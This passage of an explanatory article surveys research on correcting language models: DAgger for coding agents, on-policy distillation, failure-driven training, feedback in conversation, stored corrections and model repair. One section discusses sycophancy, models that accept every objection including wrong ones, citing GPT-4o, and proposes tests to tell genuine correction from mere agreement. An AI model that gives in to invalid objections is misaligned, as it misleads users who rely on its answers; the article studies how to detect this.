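The episode length doesn't appear. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, even one that can question the expert during training, improves on this for every set of policies.

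This doesn't contradict the older bound, which takes the error per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead consider the probability that the learner departs from the expert at any point in an episode. The two face the same situations until the first departure, so this probability is the same whether we measure it on the learner's episodes or the expert's. A departure reduces the episode's reward by at most $R$. Training with the log loss keeps the probability below a limit that depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their length. If the limit is 10%, the learner loses at most 10 steps' worth of reward on average in a 100-step episode and 20 in a 200-step one.

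With a fixed slip rate of 1%, the probability of departing at least once would rise from 63% over 100 steps to 87% over 200. The result implies that the slip rate falls as episodes get longer. This is possible because a longer demonstration contains more examples from which to learn the same parameters.

The result depends on three conditions:

- **The learner can represent the expert.** If even the best available policy makes some errors per step, those errors can multiply with the length of the episode as before.
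- **The policy uses the same parameters at every step.** With separate parameters for each step, the set of policies grows with $T$ and the $T^2$ penalty returns. DAgger can then do better.
- **The expert doesn't act at random.** If it does, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, although questioning the expert doesn't remove this problem in general either.

In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't noticeably increase the shortfall. The imitator had the same architecture as the expert, which guaranteed the first condition. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow with sequence length, apparently because longer ones needed a more complex policy.

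Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that have little to do with the length of the task. In one of their constructions, the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern, but the right response to a wrong first move is simple. An imitator has to learn the pattern, but DAgger can ignore it and learn the response instead. The theorem also doesn't cover the kart experiment, because a linear controller almost certainly couldn't reproduce a person's steering exactly. It probably doesn't cover a small language model that copies a much larger one either, for the same reason.

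### Software agents that take turns with a teacher

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to language-model agents that fix bugs. Such an agent searches through files, edits code and runs commands over many turns, and an early mistake, such as editing the wrong file, can spoil everything after it. The students were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model made for programming.

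At each turn, a random draw decided whether the teacher or the student acted. The teacher labelled every turn, including those where the student acted, and the student then trained on those labels. There were five rounds of 512 tasks. The teacher acted on every turn in the first round, on 80% in the second and on 60% from the third onwards. In a second version, the student acted alone for a random number of turns, and then the teacher finished the task.

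The strongest rival was on-policy distillation. Ordinary distillation trains a student on text the teacher has written, but in use the student has to continue its own text, mistakes included. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch exposure bias and notes that it gets worse over long tasks. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole answer and the teacher only scores it, by giving the probability it would have assigned to each token (a word or part of a word). As *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, a common version minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

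$$\sum_x S(x)\,\bigl(\log S(x) - \log T(x)\bigr),$$

where $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to a text $x$. Each text therefore counts in proportion to how often the student would write it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds log 60, or about 4.1, to the total. If they agree, it adds nothing. The average covers only what the student writes, so there is little direct penalty for never trying something the teacher would have done.

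DAgger and on-policy distillation both use situations the student reached, but a DAgger teacher gives the action it would take, while a distillation teacher only scores the student's. Some researchers also favour on-policy data because it seems to cause less forgetting. However, the standard form of on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which closed commercial models often don't provide. Li and colleagues add that a weak student's early attempts mostly fail, so the teacher spends much of its effort scoring failed attempts.

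They tested the agents on 100 held-out tasks from the training collection and on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. They used 466 of its 500 tasks because the other 34 wouldn't run on their system.

| Training | 4B, held-out tasks | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, held-out tasks | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11.2% | 2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8% | 11.6% | 4% | 8.2% |
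| Copying the teacher's successful runs | 15% | 22.9% | 12% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16% | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 16% | 24.5% | 17% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing (DAgger) | 17% | 27.3% | 19% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points with the smaller student and 3.6 with the larger one. The 3.9-point difference is 18 tasks out of 466. The table has no error bars, but the standard error of that difference would be nearly 3 points if the two results were independent. The advantage is more believable because it appears with both students and on both tests, but its size is uncertain.

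OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it had audited contained tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Faulty tests affect every row of the table, so they are a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the comparison between rows.

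The experiment also differs quite a lot from the original DAgger, which hands control to the learner. Because the teacher acts on 60% of turns, the chance that the student takes five turns in a row from a given turn is only about 1% (0.4⁵). The student therefore rarely gets far off course before the teacher takes over. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage early in training, and they have some evidence for it. With about 3,000 training samples, the 4B DAgger student solved 20 of 100 benchmark tasks, compared with 13 for on-policy distillation. But the experiment doesn't show whether letting the student act on more turns would work better later in training.

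Another measurement supports the original argument for DAgger more directly. Li and colleagues let the 4B students work alone and calculated their reverse divergence from the teacher in the situations the students reached. For the student that copied successful runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. For both mixing methods, it stayed near 0.10.

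Their analysis of the remaining failures is less convincing. They conclude that the main obstacle is now running out of context, the amount of text the model can take in at once. This is the most common reason the DAgger agent submits no solution, but it failed to submit one on only 2.1% of tasks, or about ten. On most of the tasks it failed, it submitted a patch, and the most common verdict was that the solution was wrong.

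### When the teacher's advice becomes unreliable

The Mario planner could read the game's internal state, so it could choose the right action in any position, however strange. A language-model teacher lacks this advantage. *Pass the Baton* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as a standard part of post-training, but warns that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as the student's text becomes less like what the teacher would write. In a long chain of reasoning, an early mistake can affect everything the teacher scores afterwards.

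In *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call prefix failure. When the student's attempt starts badly, the teacher's probabilities are split between two kinds of continuation, presumably continuing the error and correcting it, which gives the student a confused signal. They say that giving the worst tokens less weight doesn't solve this. Their method first revises the student's attempt under the teacher's guidance, then distils from the revised version. The revision stays close to what the student could have written itself, because otherwise the method would become ordinary distillation.

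A stronger teacher isn't always better. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher tested produced the most striking failure. The paper reports that whether a teacher's scores separated the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones predicted the course of training better than the teacher's own ability did. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) points out that a student may overtake a fixed teacher on some problems, and the teacher's preferences can then make successful answers worse.

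### Searching for failed problems with a verifier

When a program can check answers, researchers don't need an expert to judge them. In *Teaching by Failure*, Vejendla (2025) calls his method counter-example-driven curricula. He trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10,000 additions of numbers with up to three digits. Then, in each of five rounds, a generator produced 50,000 new problems, the model answered them, and a calculator found the wrong answers. Each time, he added the problems the model got wrong, with the correct answers, to all the earlier training data and fine-tuned the model on the combined set. He left out near-copies of existing examples so that one kind of error wouldn't dominate.

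The main score is the area under the curve of accuracy against length, on lengths beyond those in the original training set. It runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Addition | Sorting | Matching brackets | News topics | Emotions | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Random new examples | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
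| Changed architecture (ALiBi) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Training on failures | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

ALiBi makes the network attend less to tokens the further away they are. On all three text tasks, using ALiBi and training only on the original data worked better than training on failures.

The improvement in addition from 0.02 to 0.61 is large, but the generator drew longer numbers in each round, up to 11 digits by the fifth. The model had therefore practised on many of the lengths in the test and wasn't extrapolating from three digits alone. This also makes the comparison with ALiBi on arithmetic unfair. The paper reports that training on failures took 5.6 hours to reach a score of 0.25 in sorting, compared with 16.5 hours when adding random examples. But random examples reached only 0.16 in the main results, so that comparison must rest on a different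 or longer run.

The search found new weaknesses as the model overcame old ones. Errors involving a single carried digit made up 65% of the total in the first round but only 5% in the fourth. In the third round, the most common error was an answer of the wrong length. Yet the final model solved only 5.2% of subtraction problems without further training, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on the original data. Either it had learned little about arithmetic in general or it couldn't apply what it had learned to a new symbol.

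The text tasks had no generator of new cases. Instead, the program picked long examples from the existing training set for which the model gave the correct label a probability below one half. This puts more weight on hard examples the model already had, which may be why the method helped less on these tasks. The study is small and has a single author, and its results need replication at a larger scale.

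### New problems built from persistent failures

Practising the same failed problem over and over may teach a model only that problem. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, instead use a model's failures to decide what kind of new problems to write. SwS stands for self-aware weakness-driven problem synthesis. It begins with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that have known answers. A problem counts as a persistent failure if the model's accuracy on it never reaches 50% in any pass through the data and tends to fall over time. SwS then builds new problems in five steps:

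1. A language model lists the concepts each failed problem involves, such as distances in three dimensions.
2. A program combines concepts that fit together within one branch of mathematics, with more combinations for branches where the model fails more often.
3. The language model writes a problem for each combination, and language models check its quality.
4. A separate reasoning model answers each problem several times. SwS discards the problem if fewer than half of its answers agree.
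5. The model in training attempts each problem. SwS keeps those it gets right at a moderate rate, for example between 25% and 75% of the time.

Training then continues on the original problems and 40,000 new ones. For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained the same models for the same number of steps on the original problems alone. The main result is the average score on eight mathematics benchmarks. Two of these are editions of the AIME, an American competition with only 30 problems a year, and the average counts a single attempt at each problem. Liang and colleagues also give AIME scores averaged over 32 attempts, which are less noisy, and the last column shows the gain recalculated with those scores.

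| Model | Original problems only | With new problems | Gain in points | Gain with steadier AIME scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 40.4% | 42.9% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 7B | 46.7% | 56.7% | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 32B | 60.7% | 68.4% | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 14B, supplying its own problems and answers | 56.6% | 57.8% | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Much of the 32B model's gain comes from one AIME edition, where its score rose from 6.7% to 40% on a single attempt but by only 7.2 points over 32 attempts. The gains for the 7B and 32B models are still substantial. The 7B model also solved more of the training problems it had persistently failed, improving by 20% in intermediate algebra and 5% in geometry.

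The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of targeting weaknesses from the benefit of having 40,000 additional problems. Liang and colleagues separated them better in another experiment, where they picked 40,000 problems from a large existing collection, either at random or for their resemblance to the model's failures. Training on the problems that resembled failures worked better, while the random ones soon became too easy for the model to learn much from.

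The last row of the table shows how much SwS depends on other models. When the 14B model wrote, checked and answered the problems itself, the gain almost disappeared. Liang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't write problems hard enough to help on the most difficult benchmarks.

They also claim that a weaker teacher can supply the answers, because step 5 removes many of its mistakes. If the teacher's answer is wrong, the student rarely gives the same wrong answer, so the student's measured accuracy on that problem is close to zero and SwS discards it. This guards against random errors, but it would fail if student and teacher shared a systematic error and agreed on the wrong answer. The teacher in this experiment also wasn't really weaker, since it outscored the student in six of the seven branches of mathematics, all but geometry.

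### Problems far beyond the learner

Step 5 also removes problems that are too hard, for a reason that lies in the training method. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Liang and colleagues used, the model answers each problem several times. Answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and training strengthens or weakens it according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

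If one answer out of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will get all eight wrong about 92% of the time.

SwS therefore uses the worst failures mainly as a guide to what the model should practise. When Liang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the new problems, easy ones improved the model fastest but soon stopped helping. The hardest ones they tried, which the model solved one to four times out of eight, improved it more slowly but kept helping for the longest.

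A teacher that demonstrates the next step can provide a signal even where the learner always fails. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning barely improved the software agents, while copying the teacher doubled or tripled their scores. But a demonstration can be too advanced for the learner. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that small students often learn more from short explanations by smaller teachers than from the long reasoning of larger ones.

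## Can people correct a model by giving it feedback?

The teachers in most of those experiments were programs or stronger models that could label thousands of cases. A person who notices a mistake will usually write only a sentence or two about it. That message may have no effect beyond the current conversation, but a system can store it and retrieve it when a similar question comes up, or developers can use it for training. People can also write tests with a model's help and then train on the cases that failed.

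### Correction in conversation

When a user tells a chatbot that its answer is wrong, the program adds the message to the prompt, the text from which the model computes its next answer. The model's weights don't change, so the correction lasts only for that conversation, and the model repeats the mistake with the next user.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this kind of correction can achieve under nearly ideal conditions. A solver model attempted a question. If it got the answer wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, explained the mistake. A filter masked the final answer if the explanation gave it away. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in the prompt. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking.

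Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best solvers ended 15 to 25% below the target, which was the accuracy of an ideal model that made full use of the feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they ended 3 to 8% below it. Detailed feedback helped. With explanations, Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

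Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after the last round. On four tasks, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. Some of these percentages are based on very few errors, though. On AIME 2024, a gap of 15 to 25% is only about five to seven problems out of 30.

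The scores on multiple-choice questions are less impressive than they look, because random guessing among four options would find the right one within ten attempts about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Llama-4-Maverick reached 96.5% on GPQA, whose questions normally have four options, but only about 86% when the feedback was just that the answer was wrong. It could only do worse than random guessing by repeating answers it had been told were wrong. Jiang and colleagues noticed this repetition on similar tests, where models often stuck to one or two options. When they had two of the Llama models draw 25 answers and discarded the ones already rejected, accuracy improved but remained below the target.

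The researchers couldn't find out why solvers resisted feedback. Solvers that were more confident in their first answers were no more resistant, and neither the familiarity of the topic nor the number of reasoning steps made a clear difference. Different models also got stuck on different questions. One result suggests that a well-learned rule can interfere with correction. With feedback, both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no model got above 20% when it had to multiply such numbers by the rules of base 16. The feedback was also worse on the base-16 task, but the solvers scored below even the lower target that this implied.

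Newer results are more encouraging. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how often a model fixes a flawed answer with and without feedback on it:

| Flawed answers | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 synthetic | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| 2,000 synthetic | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| 1,000 naturalistic | Large | 70% | 89% |
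| 1,000 naturalistic | Small | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped the small model more, but on the naturalistic answers the small model with feedback still did worse than the large one without it.

### Storing corrections for later

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could answer "wood" when someone asked for a word similar to "good", because it took the question as a request for a word that sounds the same. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *MemPrompt*, built a system that remembers corrections of such misunderstandings:

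1. The model gives its answer together with its interpretation of the question, for example that the user wants a homophone.
2. If the interpretation is wrong, the user explains what they meant. They don't have to know the right answer.
3. The system stores the question together with the explanation.
4. When a new question arrives, the system looks for the most similar stored question. If the two are similar enough, it adds the stored explanation to the prompt.

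In the experiments, a program simulated the user. On five kinds of question about words, GPT-3 interpreted the task correctly 37% of the time without the memory and 98% with it. It was correct 80% of the time when every prompt was filled with the most recent corrections, relevant or not. There were only five possible interpretations, so a single explanation could cover many later questions with similar wording. Accuracy rose less, from 34.4% to 45.2%, on moral judgements about everyday situations, where two questions can involve the same principle without sharing any words.

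*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that stores users' corrections of facts. TeachMe shows the premises from which its answer follows, so that a user can find the false one. In one example, it answered that a magnet can attract a penny because pennies are made of magnetic metal. The user pointed out that pennies are made of copper. TeachMe then gave the same answer, now on the premise that magnets attract copper, and the user marked this premise as false. When someone later asked about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieved the stored correction and answered correctly.

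Eight people from the researchers' institute tried to teach the system by correcting its answers to five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. Its accuracy on 26 other questions rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. The test questions depended on the same five facts as the teaching questions, so the result shows that a correction can carry over to other uses of the same fact, but not that the system reasons better in general.

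Some of the improvement was luck. In a larger experiment with simulated users, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 answers that had changed from wrong to right. In 12 of them, the system had retrieved an irrelevant fact that happened to shift the scores in favour of the right answer. Irrelevant facts can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. One user had taught the system that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns. When asked which animal breathes with gills, the system retrieved this fact and changed its answer from salmon to penguins.

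Storing a correction does not change the wrong rule in the model's weights, so the error returns whenever the system fails to find the correction. In 27 of 50 remaining errors that the researchers examined, the necessary fact was in the memory but the search missed it. A shared memory will also collect contradictory corrections from different users, and some malicious ones. Madaan and colleagues see the memory as a temporary store that developers can later use as training data for the next version of the model.

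### Feedback on the model's reasons

A label tells a model that its answer is wrong, but not which feature misled it. In explanatory interactive learning, the model also presents an explanation of its answer, such as a heatmap, and a person corrects the explanation. Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, in *Learning by Self-Explaining* (2024), describe the usual way to train on such corrections, which is to add an explanation loss to the ordinary one:

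$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda L_{\text{explanations}}.$$

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the following explanation term:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2.$$

Here $x_{nd}$ is feature $d$ of example $n$, for instance the brightness of one pixel, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. The person sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if the feature should be irrelevant for that example, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log-probabilities change when the feature changes slightly. The penalty therefore applies only when the model responds to a feature that someone has marked as irrelevant.

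With this term, even ordinary examples can correct a shortcut. In the two-feature model from earlier, the true feature has a weight of 0.5 and the shortcut has a weight of 1.5. Suppose a person marks the shortcut as irrelevant on an ordinary positive example. The logit is 5, so the derivative is $(1-2\sigma(5)) \times 1.5$, or about −1.48, and the penalty is about $2.19\lambda_1$. If $\lambda_1 = 1$, the penalty's gradient pushes the shortcut weight down by about 3.1, while the prediction error's gradient pushes it up by 0.0067 × 3, or about 0.02. Like a counterexample, the mark shows that the shortcut is not the intended rule, but the person doesn't have to find or create a case where the shortcut fails.

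The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training but only 55% in the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on digits without squares.

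In a toy task, two rules both fitted the data perfectly. Marking about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, was enough to make the network switch from one rule to the other. When every training batch included some marked examples, marking 50 was enough.

Ross and colleagues also avoid the problem of biased validation data. They recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the explanation term is about as large as the ordinary loss, which requires no counterexamples. If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

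Marking pixels works best when the shortcut occupies its own part of the image, like the grey square or a chest drain. It would not help with the colour tint in the earlier cancer images, because the tint covers the same pixels as the cells. The derivative also measures only the model's response to slight changes, so a model with a small penalty might still respond to a larger change in the marked feature.

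If nobody knows what to mark, the researchers suggest training a second network with a penalty on the features the first one relied on, then a third, and letting an expert choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network reached normal accuracy, but by the last round some networks had started to use the squares again.

Stammer and colleagues replace the person with a second model, the critic, which rates each explanation by how well it can do the task using that explanation. They report that this makes the original model rely less on misleading features. But if a shortcut predicts the label perfectly in the critic's data, it also helps the critic do the task, so someone would still have to specify the intended rule.

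Their method was partly inspired by evidence that people learn better when they explain things to themselves. Williams, Walker and Lombrozo, in *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies* (2012), asked 275 adults to work out how a university ranked students from different courses, using five ranked pairs of students. The correct rule took into account how widely the scores varied in each course, but people tend to start with simpler rules, such as putting the higher score first. When four of the five pairs contradicted the simpler rules, participants who explained each ranking learned more than those who wrote down their thoughts, but explaining made no significant difference when only one pair did. Participants who did not explain did not learn significantly more from four contradictory pairs than from one. In two later experiments with 659 and 261 people, Williams,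 Lombrozo and colleagues, in *Revising Learner Misconceptions Without Feedback* (2016), again found that explaining helped when several pairs each contradicted all the common misconceptions. The benefit disappeared when different pairs contradicted different misconceptions, probably because people could explain each pair with another wrong rule. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) also reports, from three studies, that people prefer to revise their beliefs in ways guided by explanations. A language model that writes an explanation may not learn from it the way people do.

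### Writing tests with a model

The methods so far rely on someone running into a mistake. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces AdaTest, in which a person and a language model look for mistakes together. The language model proposes test cases for the model being tested. The person checks them, sorts them into topics and steers the language model towards more useful ones. Once this search has found enough errors, developers fix them, for example by fine-tuning, and the search resumes on the repaired model.

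Suppose a program that rates the mood of reviews treats "not bad" as negative. The person keeps that test, and the language model proposes similar ones, such as "not terrible" and "hardly a failure". As Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* (2022) points out, the approved tests are in effect labelled data, so they can help repair an error as well as expose it. If fine-tuning teaches the program that "not" always makes a review positive, the next round of testing can find that error too.

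Ribeiro and Lundberg tried AdaTest on eight tasks, with expert and non-expert users. They report that users were five to ten times as effective at finding errors with AdaTest as with existing methods, and could fix errors without adding new ones. The second claim is harder to establish, because a fix may cause errors that no test covers.

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, developed a similar process for images. The user describes a group of pictures in words, and the program retrieves matching ones from LAION-5B, a very large collection of images from the web. The user then labels some of them. This process needs no image generator, but it has the usual limits of searching existing data.

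### Has the model been corrected, or does it just agree?

A model may change its answer after an objection because the objection is right, or only because someone objected. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. A user gives the correct answer to the 20 it got wrong, but also wrongly objects to 10 of its right answers. If the model accepts every objection, its score rises to 90, although it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the user had wrongly objected to 30 right answers, its score would have fallen to 70.

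"Accept every objection" is itself a shortcut. It agrees with the intended rule as long as all objections are correct, and an invalid objection to a right answer is a counterexample to it. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models from earlier learned a similar rule from arithmetic problems in which the user was always right. (A later section discusses GPT-4o, a deployed model that became sycophantic.)

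A test therefore has to include both kinds of objection, in equally confident and detailed wording, so that the model can't tell them apart by style. It also needs new questions of the same kind without any objection, to check whether the model now applies the right rule by itself. The results should differ as follows:

| Model | Changes a wrong answer after a valid objection | Changes a right answer after an invalid objection | Gets new questions of the same kind right |
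|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores objections | Rarely | Rarely | No more often than before |
| Gives in to every objection | Nearly always | Nearly always | No more often than before |
| Has been corrected | Usually | Rarely | More often than before |

Asking a model to state the rule it has learned is not enough to show that it can apply the rule. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests separately whether models can define a concept and use it. Models define each of 32 concepts, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy, then have to recognise examples, produce their own and edit others. The same tasks could be used after a correction to check whether the model can apply it.

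*Feedback Friction* covers only part of this test, because its feedback came from a model that knew the right answer. Its solvers didn't accept every objection, but we can't tell how they would have responded to mistaken ones. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which misleading feedback led models astray. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, the judge checks whether the new answer resolves the issue the feedback raised. If some of the feedback was mistaken, a model could score well by following it.

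*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) comes closer to testing how models judge objections. The experiment started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "A game is an activity done for fun". One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, such as a professional poker player too stressed to enjoy the game. Another copy revised the definition, and the process repeated.

Five people with training in philosophy or linguistics, including Drucker and Mahowald, judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced in this way. On average, they accepted 32%. Opus 4.5 accepted 60% when it judged the same counterexamples. The people disagreed with Opus in 96 of their 180 verdicts on counterexamples it had accepted, but in only 12 of their 120 verdicts on those it had rejected.

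This shows that the model was more lenient as a judge, but not that it gives in to invalid objections, because the copy that revised the definitions was instructed to revise whether or not the counterexample was valid. When three other models had to respond to every objection in longer runs, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds. By Opus's ratings, accuracy stopped improving after the second round, and the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Many of the later definitions were little more than lists of special cases.

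The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. When a counterexample described children's make-believe without fixed rules, Opus considered it a game, but four of the five people did not. Pairs of people agreed with each other on between 57% and 78% of the counterexamples, while Opus agreed with the majority on 68%. A test of whether a model gives in too easily would be more reliable if it used objections that someone can check, such as claims about a calculation or a computer program.

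## Can a few corrections be applied without breaking what works?

Fine-tuning a model on ten reliable corrections takes seconds, but it can cause forgetting, the loss of behaviour that was correct before the repair. In the inoculation experiments, some models got worse on ordinary data in this way as they improved on a challenge set.

### Why training on the corrections alone causes forgetting

When the two-feature model trained on a single counterexample, it got that case right after five steps, but after fifteen it was getting ordinary cases wrong. The loss contained only the counterexample, so it didn't penalize errors on ordinary cases. Including one ordinary positive example in every step was enough to steer the update to the intended rule. After fifteen steps of this training, the true feature had a weight of 1.43 and the shortcut a weight of 0.006, and both examples had logits of about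 1.4.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes the extreme case, a model that mixes two behaviours, an old one with weight $\beta$ and a new one with weight $1-\beta$. If the training examples show only the new behaviour, the logit of $\beta$ changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r_{\text{old}}(Y)] - \beta,$$

where $r_{\text{old}}(Y)$ is the probability the model assigns to example $Y$ having come from the old behaviour. When the two behaviours are easy to tell apart, this probability is close to zero, so $\beta$ falls towards zero, even if the model contained a perfect copy of the old behaviour. If a tenth of the training examples show the old behaviour, $\beta$ settles at a tenth instead. A real model can usually tell from the prompt which behaviour is appropriate, so it doesn't have to lose the old one altogether.

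### Old examples and penalties

In *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, Malon, Li and Kruus (2022) compared several ways to correct errors in BERT, a language model that is very small by current standards. For each kind of error, they had ten counterexamples and a separate test.

The slow remedies retrain the model on all the original data with the ten counterexamples mixed in. In one version, each counterexample counts like any other example. In the other, counterexamples make up half of every batch.

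The faster remedies start from the trained model. Two of them limit how far the weights can move from their old values $\theta$ to their new values $\theta'$, either in total or individually:

$$\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert_2 \le 0.1 \quad\text{or}\quad \lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert_\infty \le 0.1.$$

Another adds a penalty for changes in the model's outputs on old inputs $x$:

$$L(\text{corrections}) + \lambda \sum_x \sum_y p_\theta(y|x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\theta'}(y|x)}.$$

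The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions. This penalty requires old inputs but no labels. It also preserves the old model's mistakes on those inputs along with its right answers.

Malon and colleagues' own method replays old examples that the repair has put in danger:

1. Fine-tune the model on the ten counterexamples until it gets them all right.
2. Go through the original training data in random order and collect 20 examples that the old model got right and the updated one gets wrong.
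3. Go back to the old weights and fine-tune on all 30 examples until the model gets them all right.

An in-danger example is also a counterexample to whatever wrong rule the model learned from the first repair. The table averages results over five kinds of error from HANS, a challenge set for natural language inference, but the times come from only one of those kinds.

| Method | Accuracy on the corrected kind | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Time |
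|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.3% | 83.8% | – |
| Ten counterexamples only | 98.6% | 81.2% | 11 seconds |
| Limit on each weight | 98.7% | 81.2% | 16 seconds |
| Limit on total change in weights | 98.6% | 81.6% | 15 seconds |
| KL penalty | 100% | 82.3% | 15 seconds |
| In-danger replay | 97.2% | 83.7% | 25 seconds |
| Mixed into all the old data | 40.3% | 83.5% | 3.5 hours |
| Half of every batch | 95.6% | 83.6% | 7 hours (estimated) |

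In-danger replay prevented nearly all the forgetting in a tiny fraction of the time full retraining took. Simply mixing the counterexamples into the training data worked badly because ten examples have little influence among hundreds of thousands. The limit on each weight made almost no difference, probably because the update was so short that no weight moved by as much as 0.1.

In-danger replay had the best ordinary accuracy of the fast methods on 11 of 13 kinds of error across three tasks. On one kind of sentiment error, it lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.5% to 88.5%, a larger drop than with any other method. Malon and colleagues also point out that their test cases came from templates, which makes an error easier to learn from ten examples than it would be in natural text.

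### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to limit the damage is to leave most of the weights alone. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum $w \cdot \varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the input. Deep feature reweighting, one of the repair methods compared earlier, keeps $\varphi$ fixed and changes only $w$. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), arguing that ordinary training often teaches a network the intended features, so the repair only has to change how much each feature counts.

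Retraining only the last layer changes a few thousand weights instead of millions, so it needs far fewer examples, and restoring the old layer undoes the repair completely. But if the earlier layers never extracted the intended feature, no choice of last-layer weights $w$ can recover it. A feature may also combine the intended cue with the shortcut, in which case the last layer can't use one without the other.

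Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, it helped a lot on the follicle images but hardly at all on one version of the squares. The model may still have learned the right feature for the squares, because there were so few images to retrain on.

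### Editing the weights of one layer

Model editing calculates a change to one layer directly instead of training it. The layer multiplies an incoming vector $k$, called the key, by its weight matrix $W$ to produce an outgoing vector $v = Wk$, called the value. Suppose the key $k^*$ should produce a new value $v^*$. Rank-one editing uses the update

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top,$$

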